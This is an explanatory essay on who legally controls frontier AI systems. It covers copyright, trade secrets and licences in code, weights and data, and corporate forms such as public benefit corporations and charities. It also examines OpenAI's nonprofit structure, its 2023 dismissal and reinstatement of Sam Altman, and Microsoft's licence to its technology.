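# Who controls an AI system: ownership, licences and corporate structure, and whether a developer can put public benefit before profit

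## What can be owned in an AI system, and who decides by default

Whoever controls an AI system can decide how to develop it, who may use it, and whether anyone outside the developer gets it at all. At OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the few other companies that build the most capable systems, this power rests on property law, contracts and company charters, most of which took shape long before the technology. Several of these companies also say they have a public purpose, usually some version of making advanced AI safe or widely beneficial, and some have adopted unusual corporate structures to support it. The practical test of such a structure is whether the people in charge could refuse a profitable course for the public's sake, and who could stop them.

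Who controls an AI system depends partly on which parts of it can be owned. No single legal right covers a whole system. The United States has no intellectual property statute specific to AI, so lawyers work out which right applies to each part, as the law firm Sidley Austin does in Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026).

### The parts of a system and the rights in each

The most familiar protection for source code, the human-readable programs that train, run and serve a model, is copyright. It gives the author of a program the exclusive right to copy, change and distribute it from the moment the code is written. But copyright covers only how the author expressed the program, not what the program does, so a rival may study its behaviour and write another that does the same job. Popa's *Ownership and Control of the Source Code* illustrates the distinction with two short programs.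 One averages a list of numbers, and almost any programmer would write it the same way. The other transforms a sentence by rules its author made up, putting alternate words in capitals and spelling the rest backwards. Popa finds the free choices that copyright rewards only in the second program.

The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them, the code to run them and enough computing power can run the model, so for most purposes the weights are the model. Developers protect them as trade secrets, which are valuable information that the law protects only while its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, such as encryption, tiered access and confidentiality agreements. Trade secret protection needs no registration and can last indefinitely. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), it also avoids arguments about authorship, because ownership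 of a trade secret derives from a legal right to possess the information. But it gives the developer no claim against a competitor who independently arrives at similar weights, and it ends if the weights are published.

Much of the training data belongs to other people. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge in California held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that downloading pirated copies to keep as a permanent library was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,100 a title (Veltman, 2026, *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*). A developer's own claim to its datasets is weak. US copyright can cover an original selection or arrangement of material but not the facts in it, and the US has no separate database right like the EU's. Here too, developers rely on secrecy and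 on contracts with the people they give access to.

Copyright doesn't cover methods (model designs, training techniques, the knowledge of what failed), and patents cover only some of them. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*, the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patents, held that applying generic machine learning to a new field is not patentable, though an improvement to the machine learning itself still can be. A patent application must also disclose how the invention works, so developers commonly patent selected improvements and keep the rest secret.

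Unlike the other parts of an AI system, chips and data centres are physical property, which the law clearly protects. But many developers rent computing capacity from cloud companies. These developers have a contract rather than ownership of the hardware, and the supplier has some say over how they use it.

### Why the employer owns what its staff write

Under US copyright law, an employer counts as both the author and the first owner of anything an employee creates within the scope of the job, including code, unless the two have signed an agreement to the contrary. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Made for Hire* sets out this rule. Work commissioned from an outside contractor belongs to the client from the start only if both sides sign a document that says so and the work falls into one of nine listed categories, which include translations, tests and atlases. Computer programs as such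 are not on the list, so companies have contractors assign their rights by contract. Patent rights belong first to the inventor, but employment agreements normally transfer them to the company in advance. European law insists more firmly on the human developer as author, but Popa describes presumptions there that also move the economic rights to the employer, within limits.

A researcher who thinks a release is dangerous can argue against it, refuse to work on it or resign, but has no ownership right that would let them block it.

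### Machine-written code and machine-made weights

The employer's title to code depends on the code having a human author, and humans are writing a shrinking share of it. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May. Google puts the AI-written share of its new code at 75%.

In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the US Copyright Act requires a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had tried to register an image with his "Creativity Machine" as its sole author. He also argued that he should own the copyright under the work-for-hire rule. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's summary, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the trial court rejected that argument because the image had never qualified for copyright. This matters to software companies because they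 own the copyright in their employees' code under the same rule, and if no human wrote the code, there is no copyright for the company to own. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

Thaler claimed no human contribution, so his case leaves open how much is enough. The Copyright Office had taken a position on that in January 2025. Its announcement, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), limits protection to outputs in which a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements". In the Office's view, prompts alone do not achieve this with current technology, however detailed they are, because the system, not the user, determines how an idea is expressed, and repeatedly submitting revised prompts only produces more chance results. What a person adds, edits or creatively arranges can still qualify. Two applicants are testing this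 view in court. One of them, Jason Allen, made his image with more than 600 prompts and further work in Photoshop, according to Mondaq's *Copyrighting AI And Art* (2026). On 25 November 2026, *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* (Myers, 2026) described his suit as awaiting a decision without trial.

Opinions differ on how much of this should worry a software company. Kühn (2026), in *No Serious Implications for FOSS from SCOTUS' Denial*, calls the Thaler case extremely limited in scope, and Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts little practical effect, since applicants can name the AI's user as the author. Both seem right about Thaler, but they are less reassuring about the Office's position on prompts, which is the obstacle an engineer directing a coding agent faces.

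*Copyrightability of LLM-generated code*, from the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), takes a middle position based on *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with AI-generated pictures. The Copyright Office refused to protect the individual pictures but accepted the human author's text and her arrangement of the whole. By analogy, a company whose engineers designed the structure of a program could own the program without owning every file in it, and a rival might be free to copy the machine-written files. Registration does not settle which files those are, because applicants can disclaim AI-generated code without going line by line, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Makes Securing Copyright Protection for Software Code Tricky* points out. The difficult task of proving which code is protected is left to the infringement suit. British and Irish law offer broader protection by treating whoever made the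 arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author, though the FSFE notes that no UK court has yet applied the rule to the output of a language model.

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in a routine update. The release contained 512,000 lines of code, but not the weights of the model behind the tool. Within hours the code was no longer secret, which left copyright as Anthropic's main claim against outsiders. Anthropic sent takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and over 8,000 copies were removed from the code-hosting site GitHub, according to Freire's *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright* (2026). Such a notice asserts a copyright, but Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had already announced that Claude wrote "pretty much 100%" of his team's code. The legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating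 the World, in *Will Anthropic stop boasting its “100% vibe coded” computer programs* (2026), pointed out that opponents can use such statements to argue that no copyright exists. The blog disagrees with the Copyright Office, but advises companies to stop boasting until the courts have ruled. Meanwhile a developer had used an AI tool to rewrite the whole program in Python, and the rewrite drew 100,000 endorsements on GitHub in a day, according to O'Reilly's *Who Owns the Code Claude Wrote*. Whether a rewrite infringes depends on how much protected expression it keeps from the original, which is hard to judge when nobody knows how much of the original was protected.

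The case for copyright in weights is weaker still, because an optimisation procedure, not an engineer, sets the numbers. Chambers considers weights unlikely to qualify for copyright or, as bare numerical values, for a patent, and reports that as of mid-2026 no US decision had squarely established copyright in them. Developers choose the data, design and training settings, but those choices relate to the weights roughly as a prompt relates to an image. If the Copyright Office is right about prompts, such choices are a weak basis for claiming authorship. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* explores database protection, which would help only where the law has a database right.

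Both doubts leave developers relying on secrecy and contract. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* calls contract drafting the last real line of defence. Copyright binds everybody, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and trade secret law stops only people who get or use the information improperly. Competitors can exploit these limits through distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, recounts Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, extracted Claude's abilities through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. But US trade secret law allows anyone to take apart a publicly available product to learn how it works, and the article concedes that a paying customer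 who studies a model's answers looks much like this. Fake accounts make a trade secret claim easier to press, while a customer who signed up honestly but broke the terms of service would perhaps face only a contract claim.

Control over weights therefore depends largely on keeping them private. A developer with the only copy can withhold the model without going to court. Once it publishes the weights, it can rely only on its licence terms, which are hard to enforce against people who never agreed to them because it is unclear whether copyright protects weights.

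### Who decides when the owner is a company

A company is a legal person and can own everything described so far, but people have to act for it. In Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate, the board of directors manages the business and hires and dismisses the chief executive. Shareholders elect the directors, normally with one vote per share, although a company can create classes of shares with extra votes or none. Shareholders cannot order a board to release a model, but they can replace the directors with ones who will.

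Directors owe fiduciary duties, which oblige them to act with care and loyalty for the company and its shareholders. The underlying cases give directors far more discretion than the traditional summary that they must maximise stockholder value (as in Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, 2013). Taken literally, that summary would make any costly safety measure unlawful.

In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), the Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of Ford's shares, sued in Michigan because Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends while the company held an enormous surplus. Ford wanted to build a new plant and cut the price of his cars, and he testified that he meant to spread the benefits of industry to more people. The case is remembered for the state supreme court's holding that a business corporation exists primarily for its shareholders' profit. The court ordered a dividend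 of about $19 million but refused to block the new plant, on the ground that judges are not business experts.

*eBay v. Newmark* (2010) is the nearest Delaware equivalent. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster controlled craigslist, a classified-advertising site that charged for very few of its listings, and eBay owned 28% of it. To protect the site's culture from eBay, the two men adopted a "poison pill", which dilutes the stake of any shareholder who buys beyond a set limit. The Delaware Court of Chancery struck down the pill but did not order craigslist to charge for more listings. It held that directors of a for-profit company could not defend a policy whose admitted aim was not to maximise the company's value for its stockholders.

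The business judgment rule protects directors in most disputes. Courts presume that directors acted properly if they informed themselves, had no personal stake in the decision and acted in good faith. A shareholder who cannot overcome that presumption loses, even if the decision cost the company a fortune. A board that delays a model, and records that a harmful release would bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers, is well protected. Ford and Newmark got into trouble largely because they openly disclaimed the shareholders' interest.

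The law restricts a board fairly little. It mainly forbids self-dealing and openly deciding to run the company for someone else at the stockholders' expense. Most of the pressure on a board to choose the profitable option comes from the market. Investors can decline to pay for the next training run, employees paid mostly in shares can leave for a competitor, and a disappointed majority of stockholders can vote the directors out without giving a reason.

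Once Delaware directors have decided to sell control of a company for cash, *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986) requires them to seek the best price reasonably available, because the shareholders will have no stake in the company afterwards. Elon Musk offered $54.20 a share for Twitter in April 2022, or about $44 billion. The board first adopted a poison pill, as it was free to do, and then agreed to sell. After that, it could not accept a lower offer from someone else out of concern for Musk's likely effect on users, staff or public debate. When Musk tried to withdraw in July, Twitter sued to hold him to the price, and he completed the purchase in October. A sale like this can end a company's public mission if that mission depends only on the goodwill of an ordinary board.

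### What a public benefit corporation changes

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter states a public purpose. Delaware introduced the form in 2013, and the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* sets out the whole scheme in a few short sections.

A public benefit corporation's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. The statute does not rank these or make an exception for a sale of the company, so the board can presumably accept a lower bid from a buyer who would keep the mission.

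Courts hold directors to this duty only loosely. A director satisfies it with any informed, disinterested decision, unless it is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This standard is close to the business judgment rule. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director who fails in this duty but has no conflict of interest has not acted in bad faith or disloyally, so the company can shield its directors from personal damages.

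The people the purpose is supposed to benefit cannot sue, because under the statute directors owe them no duty as beneficiaries. Only stockholders who own at least 2% of the shares, alone or together, can sue. In a private company worth $100 billion, that means a stake of $2 billion. If the shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million worth is enough. The company must also report to its stockholders on the public benefit at least every two years, using standards chosen by the board. It need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

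Older guides overstate how hard it is to drop public benefit corporation (PBC) status. AALS (2021), a guide on the Association of American Law Schools website, still has an appendix on when § 363 of the statute requires a two-thirds vote. The legislature removed that requirement in 2020, and § 363 now only bars nonprofit corporations without stock from merging with a PBC. Dropping the status now follows the ordinary rule for charter amendments, under which the board proposes the change and the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares approve it, unless the charter sets a higher threshold. A controlling shareholder whose board agrees can therefore end the public purpose at a single meeting. PBC status lets directors put the public first on occasion, but very little compels them to do so.

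A charity has no shareholders, nobody may draw out its profits, and its directors owe their loyalty to its charitable purpose. They must refuse a profitable course of action that conflicts with that purpose, whereas the directors of a public benefit corporation may refuse it but don't have to. They may not sell the charity's assets for less than they are worth, and the proceeds of a sale remain tied to the purpose. The state attorney general normally enforces these rules, because the general public lacks standing, the legal right to bring the claim. A charity may own a for-profit subsidiary and elect its board, as any controlling shareholder would.

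### One delayed model under four arrangements

Suppose a developer has finished a model that should earn $3 billion in its first year. Late tests suggest the model would help amateurs break into hospital networks, and the chief executive wants to delay its release for six months while engineers build safeguards.

In an ordinary company, the board can overrule or dismiss her. If the board backs her, shareholders can elect a new board. A lawsuit is a small threat as long as the minutes record that the delay serves the company's own long-term interests. An impatient buyer with cash is a larger threat, at least if the directors are willing to sell.

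If the company is a public benefit corporation (PBC), the same people hold the same powers, but the directors can record their real reason, that they do not want hospitals to suffer, without building a business case for it. Holders of 2% of the shares could sue the board for neglecting investors or, if it had released the model, for neglecting the hospitals. Either suit would probably fail. Shareholders with a majority of the votes could still replace the board and, if the board agreed, change the charter.

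If a charity has enough votes to elect its subsidiary's board, the charity can vote the directors out and the outside investors no longer can. An attorney general might step in if the charity let the subsidiary abandon the purpose, but would have little reason to object to six months of caution. The investors keep whatever rights their contracts give them, and the company will want more money from them for its next model.

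Suppose the developer, whatever its legal form, has already licensed its weights to a larger company, giving it permission to use them on stated terms without a transfer of ownership. The chief executive can still postpone the developer's own release. But if the licence covers the new model, and the licensee has a copy, the code and the data centres, the licensee can start selling next week and nobody in the developer's corporate structure can overrule it. Whether the developer can prevent this depends on which models the licence covers, how long it lasts, and whether the developer may suspend it on safety grounds.

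Anyone who wants to know whether a particular developer could carry through such a delay has to find out four things:

1. Who owns the system?
2. Who else holds a licence to it?
3. Who appoints the people who make the decisions?
4. Who can enforce the stated purpose in court?

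## OpenAI as a charity: nonprofit ownership and the dismissal of its chief executive in 2023

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charity with no shareholders. In 2019 investors put money into a subsidiary of the charity, but the charity's board kept the right to dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman. Within five days he was back as chief executive, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him had left the board.

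### What the founders promised, in public and in private

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the charity filed with California's attorney general, includes the certificate of incorporation that created OpenAI under Delaware law. Its stated purpose was to fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". The technology would benefit the public, and OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". To open-source a program is to publish its code for anyone to use and change. The words "seek to" and "when applicable" left the directors to judge when OpenAI should do so.

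The terms on money were much stricter. OpenAI was "not organized for the private gain of any person". Its property was permanently dedicated to its charitable purpose, and no director, officer or other private person could take a share of its income or assets, though it could pay salaries and do business on fair terms. If it closed, any assets left after paying its debts would go to another charity or to the government. OpenAI amended the certificate in 2020. According to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, by critics of a later restructuring, the new purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity", and the ban on private gain remained.

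*OpenAI Email Archives* collects the founders' emails, which became public largely because Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder, sued OpenAI over its founding promises. In June 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, proposed to Musk that a foundation should own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Five people would decide the unclear cases. Researchers would receive equity through Y Combinator, so their wealth would not depend on what they built. Altman also expected "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", and Musk agreed to all of it.

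In November 2015 Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. The bylaws that took effect on 4 January 2016 contain no such clause.

Two days before that date, Musk had forwarded a warning that open-sourcing AI might make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that as OpenAI got closer to building AI "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that OpenAI need not share the science. He added that sharing everything was still right in the short term because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup".

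This was less than a month after OpenAI's incorporation, so it is hard to argue that the founders were privately firmly committed to open source and later changed their minds. But the forwarded warning also mentioned a series of interviews in which Musk, Altman and others had praised open-sourcing AI, so donors and recruits had heard a simpler promise than the one the founders were discussing among themselves.

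### Why a charity took on investors

OpenAI had announced $1 billion in funding commitments, but according to OpenAI (2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In early 2017 the founders concluded that the computing power needed for AGI would cost billions of dollars, and they did not think they could raise that much in donations.

OpenAI's founders spent the summer of 2017 negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted a majority of the equity, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. In September, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, objected that this could give him absolute control of AGI. They also disputed Musk's claim that their greatest power was their ability to leave, writing that once the company was on track to AGI, it would be "much more important than any individual". The talks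 collapsed, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

Later that year OpenAI published a charter of principles, in which it defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and declared that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. It expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. It also made an unusual promise, now generally called "stop and assist". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

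Keeping the promise would mean giving up a fortune, and OpenAI's own leaders would decide whether a rival shared its values, cared enough about safety and was close enough to success. They would also work out the details case by case. The rival had no contract to sue on. An attorney general could perhaps have argued that ignoring the promise betrayed the charity's purpose, though OpenAI described the charter as a statement of its strategy, which a board can normally revise. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that omit the promise, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

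### A company that put its investors second

In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit partnership that would employ most of the staff and take outside investment (OpenAI, 2019). The nonprofit controlled it as general partner, the partner that manages the business. Investors and employees were limited partners, who had a claim on profits but could not direct the company.

OpenAI later added more layers to its structure, and by 2023 the operating business was OpenAI Global, LLC. *Public Benefit and Private Profit* (2025) includes a diagram of the chain of control, which runs from the nonprofit's board to the nonprofit, then to a management company that the nonprofit wholly owned, and then to OpenAI Global. Most of the financial interest was held through a separate holding company, in which employees and investors had stakes alongside the nonprofit. An investor could therefore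 own a large part of the profits without being able to vote out any of the directors.

Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to the charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI printed this warning in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork. The operating agreement, the contract that governs a limited liability company, later set the same priority. These terms went further than the law on public benefit corporations. Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation would have no duty to put OpenAI's mission above all else.

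OpenAI also allowed only a minority of its directors to hold a financial stake at one time. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts.

These terms gave the board a strong defence against an investor who complained that caution had cost money. Fortune (2019) quoted Brockman as saying of the new partnership with Microsoft that if licensing some technology was contrary to the mission, "we won't do it". But the terms could not oblige investors to fund the next model or employees to stay and build it.

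### How the profit cap worked

The agreements also limited what an investor could earn, which is why OpenAI called the company "capped-profit". The cap was a multiple of the amount invested, set at 100 for the first round, and anything the stake earned beyond it would go to the nonprofit.

The amount the charity could expect depended heavily on the multiple. The table shows a $1 billion investment at the first-round cap and at a cap of 10, which was chosen only for comparison. It ignores taxes and the order in which OpenAI would pay its investors.

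| Earnings of the stake without a cap | Investor's share, cap of 100 | Nonprofit's share, cap of 100 | Investor's share, cap of 10 | Nonprofit's share, cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 billion | $0 | $5 billion | $0 |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | $0 | $10 billion | $40 billion |
| $150 billion | $100 billion | $50 billion | $10 billion | $140 billion |

A hundredfold return over ten years means growth of about 58% a year. Very few investments grow that fast, so the first-round cap would have reduced investors' returns only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history. The founders thought this quite possible because they expected AGI to create far more value than the company would owe its investors.

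OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor in advance and expected it to fall in later rounds as the risk fell. Microsoft was not part of the first round, so the hundredfold cap did not automatically apply to it. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in single digits, apparently for new investors. At a cap of nine times the investment, $1 billion could return at most $9 billion.

According to OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the cap on investors' returns was meant to remove the incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. This seems right for an investor who has reached the cap. An investor well below it still gains from every extra dollar of profit and has the usual reasons to want a product released quickly. The cap was therefore better suited to sharing very large profits than to slowing down a company that was still trying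 to make them. It ended with OpenAI's recapitalisation in October 2025.

### Five days in November 2023

By November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. None of the outsiders held equity in OpenAI.

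Under the 2016 bylaws the board could remove an officer "with or without cause". The directors were also the nonprofit's only members, so they alone elected and removed directors. A majority of the members could act by written consent without notifying the others beforehand, whereas the board could act in writing only if every director agreed. Four of six directors could therefore have removed the other two from the board and then, as the whole remaining board, unanimously dismissed the chief executive, without a meeting or warning. The 2016 bylaws allowed at most seven directors, but the board had eight in March 2019, so OpenAI must have changed the bylaws, and the procedure in 2023 may have differed.

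On Friday 17 November the four other directors removed Altman as chief executive and director. They also removed Brockman as chairman, though they expected him to stay in his job. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. OpenAI (2023) announced that after "a deliberative review process" the board had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work. The announcement gave no example.

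Brockman resigned within hours. The same day, SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people had left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. Over the weekend, Altman's allies pressed for his return. The board refused and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch.

Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group. On Monday 20 November, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated the two men and resigned. The employees said Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed the letter.

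Many of the signatories also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been arranging to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. In 2015 Altman had wanted to keep researchers' wealth separate from what they built, but by 2023 their equity was in OpenAI itself. They may not have signed for the money, since many were loyal to Altman and the board had given them little reason to take its side.

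On the night of Tuesday 21 November the two sides reached an agreement. Altman returned as chief executive, but at first without a seat on the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. According to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*, Altman later testified that the outgoing board had itself rehired him and appointed its successors. No court or regulator had ordered the reversal.

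### The directors, the lawyers and the witnesses

A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm held dozens of interviews, read more than 30,000 documents and finished in March 2024. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, and the old board had accurately stated its reasons. WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without making a full inquiry, warning key stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

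The finding that the old directors told the truth about why they dismissed Altman deserves more weight than the judgement that his conduct did not require his removal, because the finding was not particularly convenient for the new board. Nobody outside can check the judgement, which suited a board that had decided to keep him.

Much more detail emerged in the spring of 2026, when Musk's lawsuit went to trial. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). She described "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause. Sutskever confirmed that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. Murati testified that Altman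 would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported. Altman blamed "misunderstandings" and told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

Accounts differ on how thoroughly the board had prepared. The directors said they had carried out a deliberative review, but WilmerHale found that they had not made a full inquiry. RTÉ reported that Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported only that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. In both accounts, the board had a written case from one of OpenAI's most respected scientists but had not put it to Altman or the staff.

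Accounts also differ on whether safety played a part. WilmerHale concluded that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. According to McCauley's testimony, as reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), she had joined a nonprofit "structured to resist pressure from investors", but this depended on executives keeping the board informed. By 2023, she testified, the directors doubted what Altman told them and doubted that they were really overseeing the for-profit company, while the stakes for safety were rising. The two accounts are compatible. The directors apparently did not dismiss Altman to stop a particular product, but they could not judge whether any product was safe if they could not believe what he told them.

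Microsoft's role in Altman's return remains disputed. Musk's lawyer called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, instrumental in the return and in the choice of the new board. Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and testified that Microsoft had asked the board for clarity while preparing to hire Altman and other staff if necessary. Even on his account, those preparations did much to make the staff's threat to leave credible.

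### Could a better-prepared board have held out?

One reading of these events is that nonprofit control failed because staff and capital could leave. The charity controlled the company, its code and its model weights, but it could not make the people who knew how to improve the models stay, or make investors keep funding them. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology, supplied its computing power and was ready to employ its staff. If the directors had held out, they might have kept the models but had few people left to run them, while the same researchers carried on inside an ordinary company. Under its charter, OpenAI was prepared to give up its lead to a safer project, but nobody had argued that Microsoft was one. Sutskever's testimony supports this reading, since he said he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

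Some of the staff might have stayed, though. Moving 700 people to a new employer would have taken time, and they stood to lose the value of their OpenAI shares if the company collapsed after they left. The directors backed down before anyone had to carry out the threat.

On the other reading, the directors had the power they needed and used it badly. They hardly made their case for removing a popular chief executive, giving employees only one sentence of explanation. They had Sutskever's memo, and Murati had similar complaints, but they lost the support of both. They had no plan for what to do if employees walked out. Yet their case was a respectable one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the jury that it is appropriate for a nonprofit's board to dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission.

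The board may have kept its plan secret because a warning would have given Altman time to organise. McCauley testified to hearing that, after his dismissal, he and Brockman were telephoning employees about "an evil coup". Fear of giving him time to organise would explain the board's silence before the announcement, but not why it still had so little to tell the staff afterwards.

There is strong evidence that the board prepared badly, but it is much less clear that good preparation would have been enough for the dismissal to stand. A full explanation might have kept more of the staff on the board's side, and a trusted interim chief executive might have calmed investors. Neither would have removed Microsoft's offer or the employees' interest in the share sale. The board also never asked the staff to choose between profit and safety, because it did not present the dismissal as a safety decision.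 Employees who would not give up Altman over a vague complaint about candour might have accepted a delay to a model they thought dangerous. The events of November 2023 are therefore better evidence of who could overrule OpenAI's board than of what its staff would do if the board refused a profitable release.

Altman gave a similar account on a podcast that came up at the trial. He said the board "had the legal ability to fire me" but "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this its own kind of governance failure.

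In March 2024 the new board added three directors, returned Altman to his seat, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, and set up a committee on the mission and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until 2024, testified that the board had lost some of its safety experience as a result of Altman's reinstatement. The hotline may give directors the kind of information their predecessors felt they lacked. But if they dismissed Altman again, staff and investors would be as free to leave as they were in 2023.

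## Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology

In November 2023, Microsoft held a licence to OpenAI's models and the methods behind them, and it supplied the data centres that ran them. It had no vote on OpenAI's board and has never owned the models. The two companies have rewritten their terms several times since 2019 and published only parts of them, mostly in short joint announcements.

### What Microsoft got for $13 billion

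Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). It received rights to the technology and a share of future profits, and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. It sold OpenAI's models to businesses through Azure, its cloud service. The companies also came to share revenue, with OpenAI paying Microsoft 20% of its sales and Microsoft paying OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's technology on Azure.

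Microsoft's profit share was capped until October 2025, but the cap was generous and apparently growing. In January 2023 a memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment, or about seven times the money. A footnote increased that figure by 20% a year from 2025, according to GeekWire, which covered the testimony of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. After four increases it would be about $191 billion. If Microsoft's stake started below this cap and grew by less than 20% a year, it would never reach the cap, and there would be no excess for the nonprofit to receive.

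Nadella wanted rights to the technology because Microsoft was giving up an alternative. He testified that the company could not build two supercomputers, one for OpenAI and one for its own AI teams, and that it was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". In an email of April 2022 he had written that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. (IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computers in the 1980s, and the supplier outgrew the customer.)

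Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology widened over time. In 2019 OpenAI called Microsoft its "preferred partner" for commercialising some of its technology. In 2020 it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to its language model GPT-3, so it could not give anyone else the same rights. By October 2025 Microsoft had rights to model designs, weights, the code that runs a trained model, the code for adapting one, and OpenAI's confidential research methods. With these rights and its own data centres, Microsoft could run the models itself.

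### What the licence allowed in November 2023

On the day OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft (2023) announced that its long-term agreement gave it "full access to everything we need to deliver on our innovation agenda". Nadella said on the podcast On with Kara Swisher (2023) that customers need not worry if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow, because "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". He said Microsoft could keep the existing products running and continue the two companies' joint work alone. "We are below them, above them, around them," he added, referring to the infrastructure and tools that Microsoft's engineers built for OpenAI.

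If he was right, OpenAI's directors could not have taken its existing models off the market by themselves. They could have ended OpenAI's own sales, but Microsoft could have kept selling the same models through Azure. To stop Microsoft, the directors would have needed its consent or some right of suspension that neither company has made public.

Improving the models also takes people who understand them, and Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. Semafor argued at the time that this offer, together with the licence, blocked almost any move OpenAI could make. A company that hires a competitor's researchers normally risks a trade secret suit if they reuse confidential methods, but a licence to those methods would have removed much of that risk. Microsoft later combined hiring with a licence in its March 2024 deal with the AI developer Inflection.

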